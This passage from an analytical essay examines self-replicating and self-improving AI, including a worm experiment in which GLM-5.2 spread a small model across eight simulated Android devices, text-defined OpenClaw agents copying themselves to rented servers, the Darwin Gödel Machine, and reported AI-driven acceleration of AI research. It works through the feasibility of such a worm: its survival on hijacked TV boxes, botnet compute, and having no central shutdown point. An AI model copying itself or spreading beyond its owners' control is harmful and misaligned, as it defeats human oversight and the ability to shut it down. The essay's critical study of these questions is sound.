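The main experiment used an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The researchers put an AI worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the worm to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle.

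Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

The first two objections matter little to a test of ability, since a criminal who released such a worm would also launch it and give it instructions. They would matter if Zhou and Freeman had claimed that models spread on their own. The lack of a login is a more serious limitation, because real devices may be harder to get into. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

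An even more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. The model that reached the eight machines had only eight billion parameters. In von Neumann's terms, the worm spread while most of C remained in one place. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped everything, whereas Zhou and Freeman warn about a replicator with "no centralized point to shut off". By Pan and colleagues' condition, the experiment did not produce a separate copy.

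To bridge this gap, Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at the historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own small weights may be possible soon after. The Dispute Index notes that they call the timing a rough estimate. The trend also covers only the model's skill. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to work at the speed of a television box and get into devices that still require a login.

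### Copying 50 kilobytes of text

An agent can have a much smaller description than any of these models. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. OpenClaw agents are distinguished from one another by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe each agent's character and aims. The agent can add to these files. OpenClaw is free to download, and the language model it uses usually runs on a company's servers.

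In the essay's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent uses her account to rent one, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files to it and starts the new agent. Uploading the files takes about 0.04 seconds over the slow home connection described above.

Two agents are now running, but it is less clear what has been copied. Their files are identical, but the model's weights were not copied, and both agents send their questions to the same model. The files are one twenty-millionth the size of the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. If the company replaces the model with a newer one, both agents may behave differently even though nobody has edited their files. Like the genome of Adami's bacterium, the files are useless in the wrong surroundings.

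A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* objected to the title. He argued that these agents are "scaffolded systems" made of code, memory and prompts, whereas a persona usually comes from a prompt and weights together. The objection to the word "personality" is reasonable. Whether the agent has replicated depends, as with the Cruzr, on which features the copy must share with the original. The owner wanted a second assistant with the same memory and tasks, and she has one. If the copy must also be able to outlast the company's service, the agent has not replicated.

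The agents also differ in how much von Neumann's components depend on their surroundings:

| | Program in Tierra | AI agent with its own weights | Agent defined by text files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Instructions in memory | Weights, with the agent's files | About 50 KB of text |
| A, which follows the description | Operating system | Inference program and hardware | Agent program and hosted model |
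| B, which copies it | The program itself | Copy command | Copy command |
| C, which directs the process | Operating system | The running agent | The running agent, through the hosted model |

The text agent carries so little with it that it is close to a trivial replicator, but its heredity is not trivial. If an agent adds a sentence to its files, its copies inherit the sentence. According to the essay, evolution should therefore favour agents that spread well, within limits set by the underlying model. Small text files may even be easier to vary than weights, because many changes to a page of instructions leave the agent working.

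### Obtaining a place to run, and keeping it

Copying the file is trivial for all these agents, since the operating system can copy any file. Installing and starting a model takes some skill, but even small models now often manage it. Obtaining a computer and keeping it is harder.

The RepliBench results seem to contradict this. According to AISI, the models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to replicate onto it. However, the tasks for obtaining computing power included navigating a cloud provider's website, and the researchers simulated payment processors and cloud providers where they could. Completing these tasks doesn't show that a model can earn the money or convince a real company that it is a legitimate customer. In a later study led from the University of Toronto, which Clark describes in *Import AI 467*, the copying step, with the help of ready-made tools, succeeded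 more often than the attempt to obtain a machine.

A software copy costs almost nothing to make, unlike a copy of a robot, but its computer has to be rented for as long as it runs. If a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, each copy has to earn $48 a day to cover the rent, and a hundred copies have to earn $4,800. An agent defined by text files can run on a much cheaper server, but it has to pay for the hosted model's answers.

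*Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some hosting is free, and that an owner may have left the agent a credit card. Over time, though, the agent would probably have to raise money, and many early experiments with self-funding agents have failed. The hosting company can shut down its server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and a payment service can block its funds. The agent may be able to switch to another host, model or currency, but only if another company or network accepts it or fails to notice it.

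The owners of television boxes pay for the electricity that a worm on them uses, but the worm loses a box when its owner unplugs, resets or replaces it. Suppose this happens after 100 days on average. A copy of the model split across 15 boxes then loses its first box after an average of 100/15 days, or less than a week. The copy stops working if no other box holds the same piece of the model.

If groups set up new groups fast enough to double in number every three days, their growth rate before losses is ln(2)/3, or 0.23 a day. Losses at a rate of 15/100, or 0.15 a day, reduce the growth rate to 0.08 a day and lengthen the doubling time to between eight and nine days. If the boxes last less than 65 days on average, groups fail faster than they form, and the worm dies out. Spare copies of each piece would make the groups more durable, but each group would then need more boxes.

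The boxes are also poorly suited to running a model. 华尔街见闻 reports a calculation based on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them cheap television boxes and routers. If each copy of the model ran on 15 devices, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies at once. At the measured speed, these would produce a total of 52,000 tokens a second. The report gives 80,000, and equates this to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as many as fit in five ordinary AI servers. Larger models need data centres, where, as Nolan notes, developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

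## What it takes for a machine to modify itself

An AI model that copies its weights to another computer can find every mistake by comparing the new file with the old one. A machine that changes itself has no original that the result should match, so it needs another way to tell whether the change was good.

### Five steps

Take a robot that rewrites the routine controlling its grip. Suppose that it drops 5 parts in every 100 and that nobody helps it. It has to:

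1. obtain a description of the routine in a form that it can read and edit;
2. propose a change, such as closing the fingers more slowly;
3. judge whether the change helps;
4. install the new routine in place of the old one;
5. keep the ability to do all this again.

Getting the description is easy here because the routine is a file in the robot's memory. Proposing a change is also easy if quality doesn't matter, since any random edit will do, but judging the change is much harder.

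Suppose slower fingers really do reduce the drops from 5 in 100 to 4. Because the count also varies by chance, the robot would have to try each routine about 3,400 times before the difference was twice the usual chance variation. At ten seconds a try, testing both routines takes 19 hours, whereas copying the file takes less than a second.

The test also has to be very accurate if most proposed changes are harmful. Suppose one proposed change in ten helps, each of the other nine does as much harm as the helpful one does good, and the robot installs every change that passes. Out of 100 proposals, a test that is right 80% of the time passes 8 helpful changes and 18 harmful ones, so the robot gets worse. The robot improves only if the test is right more than 90% of the time.

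The main difference from copying is that a machine that improves itself must be able to tell better versions from worse ones, while von Neumann's copier, B, can copy a tape without understanding it. The machine doesn't need to know why one version is better. The robot can discover that slower fingers drop fewer parts without any theory of friction, and natural selection improves organisms with no understanding at all. But a version is only better by some standard, and someone or something has to supply that standard. A robot that judged itself only by dropped parts might end up with a grip so slow that it held up the whole line.

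Installing a change can go wrong too. A bad grip routine does little harm if the robot can restore the old one. But if the robot edits the program that makes and installs its changes, one mistake may leave it unable to make any further changes, including the one that would fix the mistake. By contrast, a machine that makes a bad copy of itself is still intact and can try again.

### Weights, code or a successor

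An AI system can change its weights, the code around them, or the training of its successor, and how hard the steps are depends on which one it changes.

The weights are easy to read but hard to interpret, because the numbers have no labels. A model with 500 billion parameters cannot search the list for the ones responsible for its mistakes in arithmetic. Instead, a training program uses many examples to calculate small changes to the weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself. Its games were easy to judge because the rules determine who won. As AlphaZero improved, its games became better examples to learn from, but the training program remained as DeepMind's engineers had written it.

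The surrounding code, such as the agent program that carries out a model's commands, is ordinary text. The model can read and edit it, test the result within hours, and restore the old version. The weights stay the same, which limits what better code can achieve.

An AI agent can also help train a successor by writing training code, preparing data or designing the new model's structure. This improves the series of models but leaves the agent itself unchanged, so strictly speaking it is not self-modification. Judging an idea takes a lot of computing time in this case because nobody can be sure that it works until they have trained a model with it, and even a small trial needs scarce chips.

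### Good's last invention

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for where this could lead. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

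The first step of the argument is strong. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. What happens after that depends on the size of the later gains. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and that each later one adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain is

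10(1 + r + r² + …) = 10/(1 − r).

With r at 0.8, ability levels off after rising by about 50 points. If r is 1 or more, ability rises without limit. The lunar factory's list of parts followed the same series, but its designers needed r below 1, whereas an intelligence explosion requires r to be at least 1, or close to 1 for a long time. Good's premises do not determine r. A more capable designer makes each gain larger, but designers tend to find the easy improvements first, which makes later gains smaller.

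### Proof before change

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a machine that rewrites its software only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine's software has two parts at the start. One acts in the world, and could be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe how the hardware passes from one state to the next, what each computation costs, what earns a reward, what the designers know about the surroundings, and the initial software itself. The machine also has a formal goal, such as the expected sum of all rewards r from the present until the end of its life at time T:

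u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

The search produces pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the software and a proof. When the search finds a proof that running the program now leads to a higher u than leaving the software alone, the machine runs the program. The new software may differ from the old in every part, including the part that searches for proofs.

The axioms have to describe the software that contains them, which recalls the old objection that a self-copying machine would need a description of its description. Schmidhuber avoids this problem much as von Neumann did. The software is in memory, so the machine can run it as a program and also read it as data while constructing a proof.

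The machine judges each rewrite mechanically. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert a false theorem. To avoid accepting a small improvement and missing a larger one, the machine must also prove that making the rewrite now is better than leaving its software alone and continuing to search. Each rewrite is therefore the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

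Earning the most reward can conflict with keeping the ability to self-modify. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber points out that the best rewrite may be one that destroys the proof searcher. For example, a machine with only a minute left to run might earn more reward by spending the whole minute on its task than on searching for further rewrites.

Because the machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change is useful, it misses some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. In some specially constructed environments, it would never change at all. A real machine also has to find its proofs in a reasonable time. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite's usefulness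 has no proof, people cannot do much about it either. This is unconvincing, because engineers adopt useful changes every day by testing them, without proving anything.

### Change, test, keep

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a trial. It argues that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may make a coding agent more reliable, or it may confuse the agent because the tool was designed for a different setup.

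The system starts with an archive containing a single coding agent. The agent is a small program built around an existing language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others because they could not continue the process.

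After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, while the first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to use a model to choose the best attempt.

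A system that selects agents by a test can produce agents that are good only at that test. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried the best agents on another benchmark and with another model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the original agent. The gain was much smaller for the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20% for the original agent.

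Choosing an agent by its score on a small test can exaggerate its improvement. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14% to 38%, a larger gain than on the full benchmark. The top scorer on 50 tasks is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so the gain on the full benchmark is the better estimate.

Two comparisons help show whether the improvement was recursive. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents being modified could get better at programming but the agent modifying them could not. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, which suggests that later agents in the full system were better at making improvements as well as at the tests. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The best SWE-bench agent in the full system descended from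 two agents that had scored lower than their parents, so keeping only agents that scored higher than their parents would have eliminated those two ancestors.

The agents could edit their own Python code but not the weights of the language model that wrote it. They also could not change the benchmark, how the archive worked or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model to future work, and they expect the underlying model to limit how far the process can go. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

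Other systems can modify more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. This addresses the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that the agents with the best test scores are also the best at producing improvements.

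### How far AI builds AI

According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some AI companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others use it only for AI that does the whole job by itself. In the broader sense, recursive self-improvement isn't new, because researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the next for years. It is more informative to ask how much of the work AI does and how much faster the work now goes.

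In June 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures in a report that Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

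Making code run faster is a favourable case for self-improvement because the result can be timed. The amount of code engineers produce is harder to interpret. A reader commenting on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, works out a limiting case. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time on work other than writing code, such as deciding what to build. If each piece of code still needed as much of this other work, even instant coding would only double their output. Eight times as much code therefore means that the other work per piece has fallen to at most a quarter of what it was. AI may have sped up that work too, or engineers may now be adding code that they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

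Scribner reports that by September, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's research and development and taking part in 90%. "Leading" means it can do most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports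 the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the speed that results from AI's share of the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and were 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot see how the team arrived at the 80%.

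If the overall pace has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's ability as the product of the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. Only the methods are improving faster, so they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour, but also computing power for experiments. If both matter equally,

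pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With the same chips, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's own guess is about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. But this extrapolation assumes that r in Good's argument will stay high, and one doubling of the pace is little evidence about the next.

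Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name. The report adds that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process ran by itself.

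The two statements are compatible. Kavukcuoglu used the term in its wider sense, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. That help can be large without progress accelerating, if improvements are getting harder to find and AI only offsets the added difficulty. The pace may also have changed after the October report. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but frequent releases are only weak evidence that the models are improving faster.

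### The same objection to self-improvement

Suppose researchers have already designed a better model, and the data, code and chips for training it are ready. An AI agent enters the command that starts the training, and some weeks later its successor is finished. A timer could have entered the same command. Anyone who calls the Cruzr's copying trivial because the production line did the work must also call this improvement trivial. Advising people to ignore replication and watch for self-modification instead therefore doesn't help, because the surroundings can do nearly all the work in either case.

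The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1962) made a more general argument of this kind in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, maintaining that strictly no machine can organise itself. The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the reasoning in his notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby defined a machine's organisation as the rule that takes its present state to its next state, so a self-organising machine would have to change this rule.

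Let s be the state of a machine and k a setting that affects how it behaves, so that its next state is

s′ = f(s, k).

If the machine adjusts k by itself, it does so according to some rule:

k′ = g(s, k).

But then k is just another part of the machine's state, and f and g together form a single rule that never changes. If an outside device adjusts k instead, the machine's rule does change, but the device changes it. If we count the device as part of the machine, the first case applies again.

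Ashby concluded that a machine S can appear to organise itself only if it is connected to another machine, x. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes him as writing that S can then be "self-organizing within the whole S+x". His own homeostat, a machine that kept itself stable, worked this way. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's paper, explains that the homeostat's higher level reorganised its lower level at random, and that the machine had no innate tendency to change.

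Each of the systems described above has an S and an x:

| System | S, which changes | x, which brings about or judges the change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Weights | Training program and rules of the game |
| Gödel machine | All of the software | Hardware, and surroundings that supply the rewards |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' code | Language model, benchmark, archive and rule for choosing parents |
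| A company's series of models | Each successor's weights and training | Chips, current models, researchers and their tests |

Even the Gödel machine fits Ashby's argument. Schmidhuber begins with a "hardwired" function that computes the machine's next state from its current state and surroundings, and the machine can rewrite every line of its software without changing that function.

Self-modification therefore has a substrate, as self-replication does, and "self" is no more exact in one term than in the other. By Ashby's standard, even humans cannot learn by themselves, because learning takes place in a brain that follows fixed laws and receives information from outside. Shalizi doubts that most people have Ashby's strict meaning in mind when they speak of self-organisation. Because nothing can meet Ashby's standard, it also cannot distinguish an agent that starts a training run from one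 that invented the training method.

Replacing the machine with something simpler, as with the Cruzr, does distinguish these cases. If a timer started the researchers' training run, the run would produce the same successor, so self-improvement of that kind is trivial. But a timer could not have written the features that the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine added to themselves. The gains leveled off even when the original agent, which could write code well, proposed the changes in place of the later agents. So the result depended on which machine proposed the changes, although the judging and much else took place outside that machine.

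METR's estimate allows a rough version of this test for Anthropic. If the pace of improvement has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. Claude's contribution is no longer trivial, though the surroundings still contribute a great deal, because people choose the aims and supply the chips.

Self-replication and self-modification also differ over time. The thousandth Cruzr presses the button just as the first one did, and the production line does as much of the work as before. An improved machine may be able to take over work that its surroundings used to do, as Hyperagents does when it edits its own procedure for making changes. The larger system still follows a fixed rule, as Ashby could point out, but the share of the work that people do within it can shrink.

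Computing power is harder to take over. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects that if models become able to improve themselves fully, the available computing power will almost entirely determine how fast they improve. Chips would then limit progress, as the imported bearing does in the robot economy. Under Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much research labour on the same chips makes discovery only ten times as fast.

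## How copying and self-modification separate and combine

A robot that starts a production line may be unable to change a single line of its own program, and a program that keeps rewriting itself may never produce a second program. All four combinations of the two capacities exist, at least as designs:

| | Changes its own design | Does not change its own design |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | An AI agent that adds a sentence to its files, then copies them to another server | A constructor in the broadcast architecture |
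| Does not copy itself | A program that monitors its own running and edits its code | A small robot with two fixed artificial neurons |

In the broadcast architecture, machines copy themselves without containing any plan of themselves. A central computer keeps the description and sends out building instructions one at a time, for example as changes in pressure, and many simple constructors carry them out. When a constructor has assembled a second one, both follow the same broadcast. After enough rounds, the operator has a large population of identical constructors and can change the instructions so that they make something else. Freitas and Merkle, who chose this arrangement for their proposed molecular assembler, compare it to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends out RNA messages that as many as ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins.

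In von Neumann's terms, such a constructor is little more than A. It needs no B because its offspring carry no description, and the central computer performs the function of C. The constructor cannot edit its own design because it contains no description of it. Under the strict rule of Chirikjian's group, this process counts as replication but not self-replication, because an outside computer controls it.

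A single system can also keep changing without copying itself. Normally a running program does not alter its own code, and programmers correct it afterwards. In *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation*, Hickinbotham and Stepney describe "reflective" programs, which include a monitor that follows the program's execution and edits the code while it runs. The result is still one program, but it may differ greatly from the original.

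The monitor is also a running program, so a complete version of this scheme would need a second monitor for the first, a third for the second, and so on. Engineers can end the series by letting each level represent only part of the level below. Or they can give the monitor a few measurements, such as running time and memory use, instead of a full model. This uses fewer resources, but the measurements show little about why something went wrong, and the monitor misses anything the engineers didn't think to measure.

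*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, describes a machine that can neither copy nor modify itself, a desktop robot that avoids obstacles using a circuit of two artificial neurons. Engineers train the circuit beforehand and do not change it afterwards. The circuit is a step towards a self-replicating machine for the Moon, for which Ellery and Eiben propose separate ways to block learning, evolution and copying. Fixed connections would prevent the machine from learning, error-correcting codes would suppress changes between generations, and withholding salt supplied from Earth would stop the copying. The separation is incomplete. No two of these circuits come out exactly alike, so each needs some fine adjustment, which is hard to allow while forbidding learning.

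Evolution does not require machines that build one another. In EvoSphere, Eiben's concept for evolving physical robots, the designs of successful robots recombine freely into new designs, but a single central facility builds every body.

### Computing anything without copying

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová proved in 2025 that a machine that can carry out any computation is not necessarily able to copy itself. This may be surprising, because every general-purpose programming language allows quines, which are programs that print their own code.

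The counterexample is a cellular automaton with one endless row of cells. Heads like those of Turing machines move along the row, reading and writing. A single head with enough space can perform any computation, but heads that come close to each other halt immediately. Each head also leaves an arrow in every cell it visits, showing which way it went, and a head that enters a cell marked by another head halts too. Each head therefore works in its own stretch of cells and cannot pass information to the others.

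Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová set a low standard for replication. A pattern must show some behaviour that lasts at least two time steps, and the number of patterns showing it must grow without limit. Nothing in this automaton meets even that standard. A head can write its own description many times, but a description does nothing without a head to read it. To multiply, a pattern would have to create new heads or recruit existing ones, and a finite pattern can disturb at most the nearest group of heads on either side. Any copies therefore stay within a stretch of limited length, which can hold only a limited number.

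A program that rewrites its own instructions is still performing a computation, so a single head could run such a program. This automaton therefore allows self-modification but not self-replication. Langton's loops, small ring-shaped patterns on a two-dimensional grid, are the reverse case. They copy themselves but cannot perform every computation. Each loop occupies 86 cells, and later designers made replicators of 12 and even five cells.

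The proof concerns an automaton whose rules keep its heads apart, and ordinary computers have no such rule. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová also show that an automaton able to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension always supports self-replicators. In their counterexample, one head cannot affect others, and no amount of computation by a single head can make up for that. Similarly, a robot in an empty room has nothing to build a copy from, however ingenious it is.

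### Changes that copies inherit

Copying and change come together in von Neumann's requirement that self-reproduction include "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations". His design meets it by means of the additional machine D, which can be anything that is not needed for copying, such as a drill. If M stands for the copying equipment, A + B + C, then Taylor's formula for the process with D on the tape becomes

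M + φ(M + D) → M + D + φ(M + D).

Suppose that an error now changes the part of the tape that describes D, so that it describes a slightly different drill, D′. The next round gives

M + D + φ(M + D′) → M + D′ + φ(M + D′).

A builds the new drill because the altered tape specifies it, and B copies that tape. The offspring therefore has both the new drill and the instructions for making it, as will every later copy unless another error occurs.

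If the parent's drill itself bends, however, the offspring still gets a straight one. Likewise, if a machine learns to drill more accurately, its offspring must learn this again unless the parent also records the improvement on its tape. Self-modification thus affects later copies only if it changes the description they are made from. Training changes an AI model's weights, and the copy command copies those weights, so a copy made after training has everything the model learned. By contrast, a Cruzr's experience reaches the next Cruzr only if somebody transfers it.

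Machines that copy themselves by inspecting their own bodies, rather than reading a tape, pass on bent parts as well as improvements. Freitas and Merkle report Peter Silcox's warning that self-inspection therefore makes it easy for such machines to evolve. But Taylor points out that von Neumann's tape has an advantage, because copying cannot be disrupted by changes to the section describing D, the machinery that copying doesn't need. A self-inspecting machine generally has no part that can be changed with certainty that copying will still work.

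A random error is more likely to be safe when the description of D makes up more of the total. If the description of A, B and C takes up 9,000 marks and that of D takes up 1,000, nine out of ten errors affect the copying equipment and may leave the offspring sterile. If D takes up 91,000 marks, only nine in a hundred do. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* cites a 2011 study in which Yinusa and Nehaniv edited the tapes of von Neumann machines by hand. Some edits prevented reproduction, others were harmless and passed to the offspring, and some lines of descent became more complex.

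Taylor distinguishes limited from indefinite heredity. With limited heredity, only a few variants of a replicator can copy their own form. Penrose's simplest blocks have two, AB and BA. With indefinite heredity, the number of such variants has no limit. If the section for D contains just 100 marks, each a zero or a one, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, although most would describe nothing useful.

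However many variants are possible, a replicator can evolve into them only if they are connected by mutations that leave it able to copy itself. Ellery and Eiben cite cases where this fails in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra, where some programs can replicate but none of their possible mutants can. Heredity is therefore a property of a whole line of descent, and watching one machine make one copy is not enough to establish it.

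Langton's loops and a later variant, the evoloops, show how much a small difference in the rules can matter. A Langton loop carries its instructions around the ring, and its offspring are exact copies. Hiroki Sayama kept this basic mechanism in the evoloops, which he published in 1999, but rewrote the grid's rules to handle collisions between loops. A collision can alter the instructions of a loop that is still being copied, and the altered loop may survive and copy itself. If a collision produces a situation that the rules do not cover, a "dissolving" state spreads through the damaged loop and erases it, freeing the space for others.

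This was enough for natural selection. Loops that copied themselves quickly and survived collisions became more common. Over time the loops shrank to the smallest possible size, and they continued to evolve long after that. The program has no measure of success, and its rules do not define what a loop is. It also has no randomness, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same history. All the variation comes from loops interfering with one another.

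### Evolution when everything is supplied

Spiegelman's RNA, which copied itself quickly in a test tube, began as the genetic material of a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, the virus has to get into a cell, and its RNA has to encode proteins for its coat and for replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the mid-1960s, Spiegelman gave the RNA plenty of replicase and nucleotides, the units of RNA, and kept adding more.

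According to Freitas and Merkle, the original strand had 4,500 nucleotides. Within 70 generations, mutants with only 220 had replaced all the others. They could not make a coat or replicase, and they had shrunk to about the length that replicase needs to recognise and copy a strand.

A rich substrate thus made copying easy without stopping evolution, and it changed which variants did best. A strand needs instructions for making replicase where nobody supplies it, but in the test tube those instructions only slowed copying. If copying time is proportional to length, a strand of 220 nucleotides is copied in a twentieth of the time the original takes. While the original copies itself once, the short strand can double 20 times, producing about a million strands.

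The experiment shows that a replicator can evolve without doing most of the work of copying itself. The RNA strands did almost none of that work. They only had to differ in ways that their copies inherited and that affected how fast they were copied. The RNA did only lose abilities, however, and Freitas and Merkle explain that shedding unneeded parts is much easier than evolving new ones. If the RNA had become any shorter, it would have needed a new way to get itself copied.

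The Cruzr at the control panel does not meet this condition, because every robot is built from the same design file, which stays in the factory. If each robot brought its own file and the line built whatever the file described, selection would act on the robots much as it did on Spiegelman's RNA. Files for robots that were quicker to build, or that returned to the panel sooner, would become more common.

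### Copying without errors

Freitas and Merkle list multiplication, heredity and variability as the three requirements for natural selection. Perfect copying never produces a new variant, so selection can act only on designs that already exist. For example, if two designs start with equal populations and one doubles every 10 days while the other doubles every 11, the first will outnumber the second by about ten to one after a year.

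Redundancy can bring copying close to perfection. The description of NASA's lunar seed has about 272 billion bits. Ellery and Eiben give one wrong bit in a million as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications, which would mean 272,000 errors every time the factory copied its description. Now suppose that it keeps three versions of each bit and goes by the majority. If errors are independent and each has probability p, a bit comes out wrong with a probability of about

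3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

which is less than one error per copy of the whole description. With five versions, at least three have to fail together, and the probability is about

10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷,

or one error in roughly 370,000 copies. The price is a description five times as long. More sophisticated codes achieve the same reliability with fewer additional bits.

Such factories would still let about three errors through in their first million copies. Ellery and Eiben accept that some divergence in a growing population is probably inevitable, so error correction may slow evolution rather than end it. Most of the errors would do nothing or cause damage. Drexler argued that mechanical replicators are brittle, so building one that could evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal" (Freitas and Merkle quote him with approval). His argument is convincing for gears and bearings, but much less so for an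 AI agent defined by a page of text, which usually still works after somebody changes a sentence.

A correct blueprint also does not guarantee an identical machine. Freitas and Merkle report Chris Phoenix's concern that a robot arm with a construction fault might tend to build arms with the same fault, even from an unchanged blueprint. The fault would pass from arm to arm much as a prion passes on its shape, and checking the blueprint would not reveal it.

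Exact copying also preserves deliberate changes. A replicator can catch accidental changes by using a checksum, a number calculated from its description, and refusing to build if the number does not match. But if a machine edits its own description and can also calculate the new checksum, its copies will inherit the edit exactly.

### Three robots that need one another

In Adams and Lipson's example of the robots A, B and C, a machine can get a copy of itself only through modification, because A can build Bs but not another A:

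| Step | As | Bs | Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
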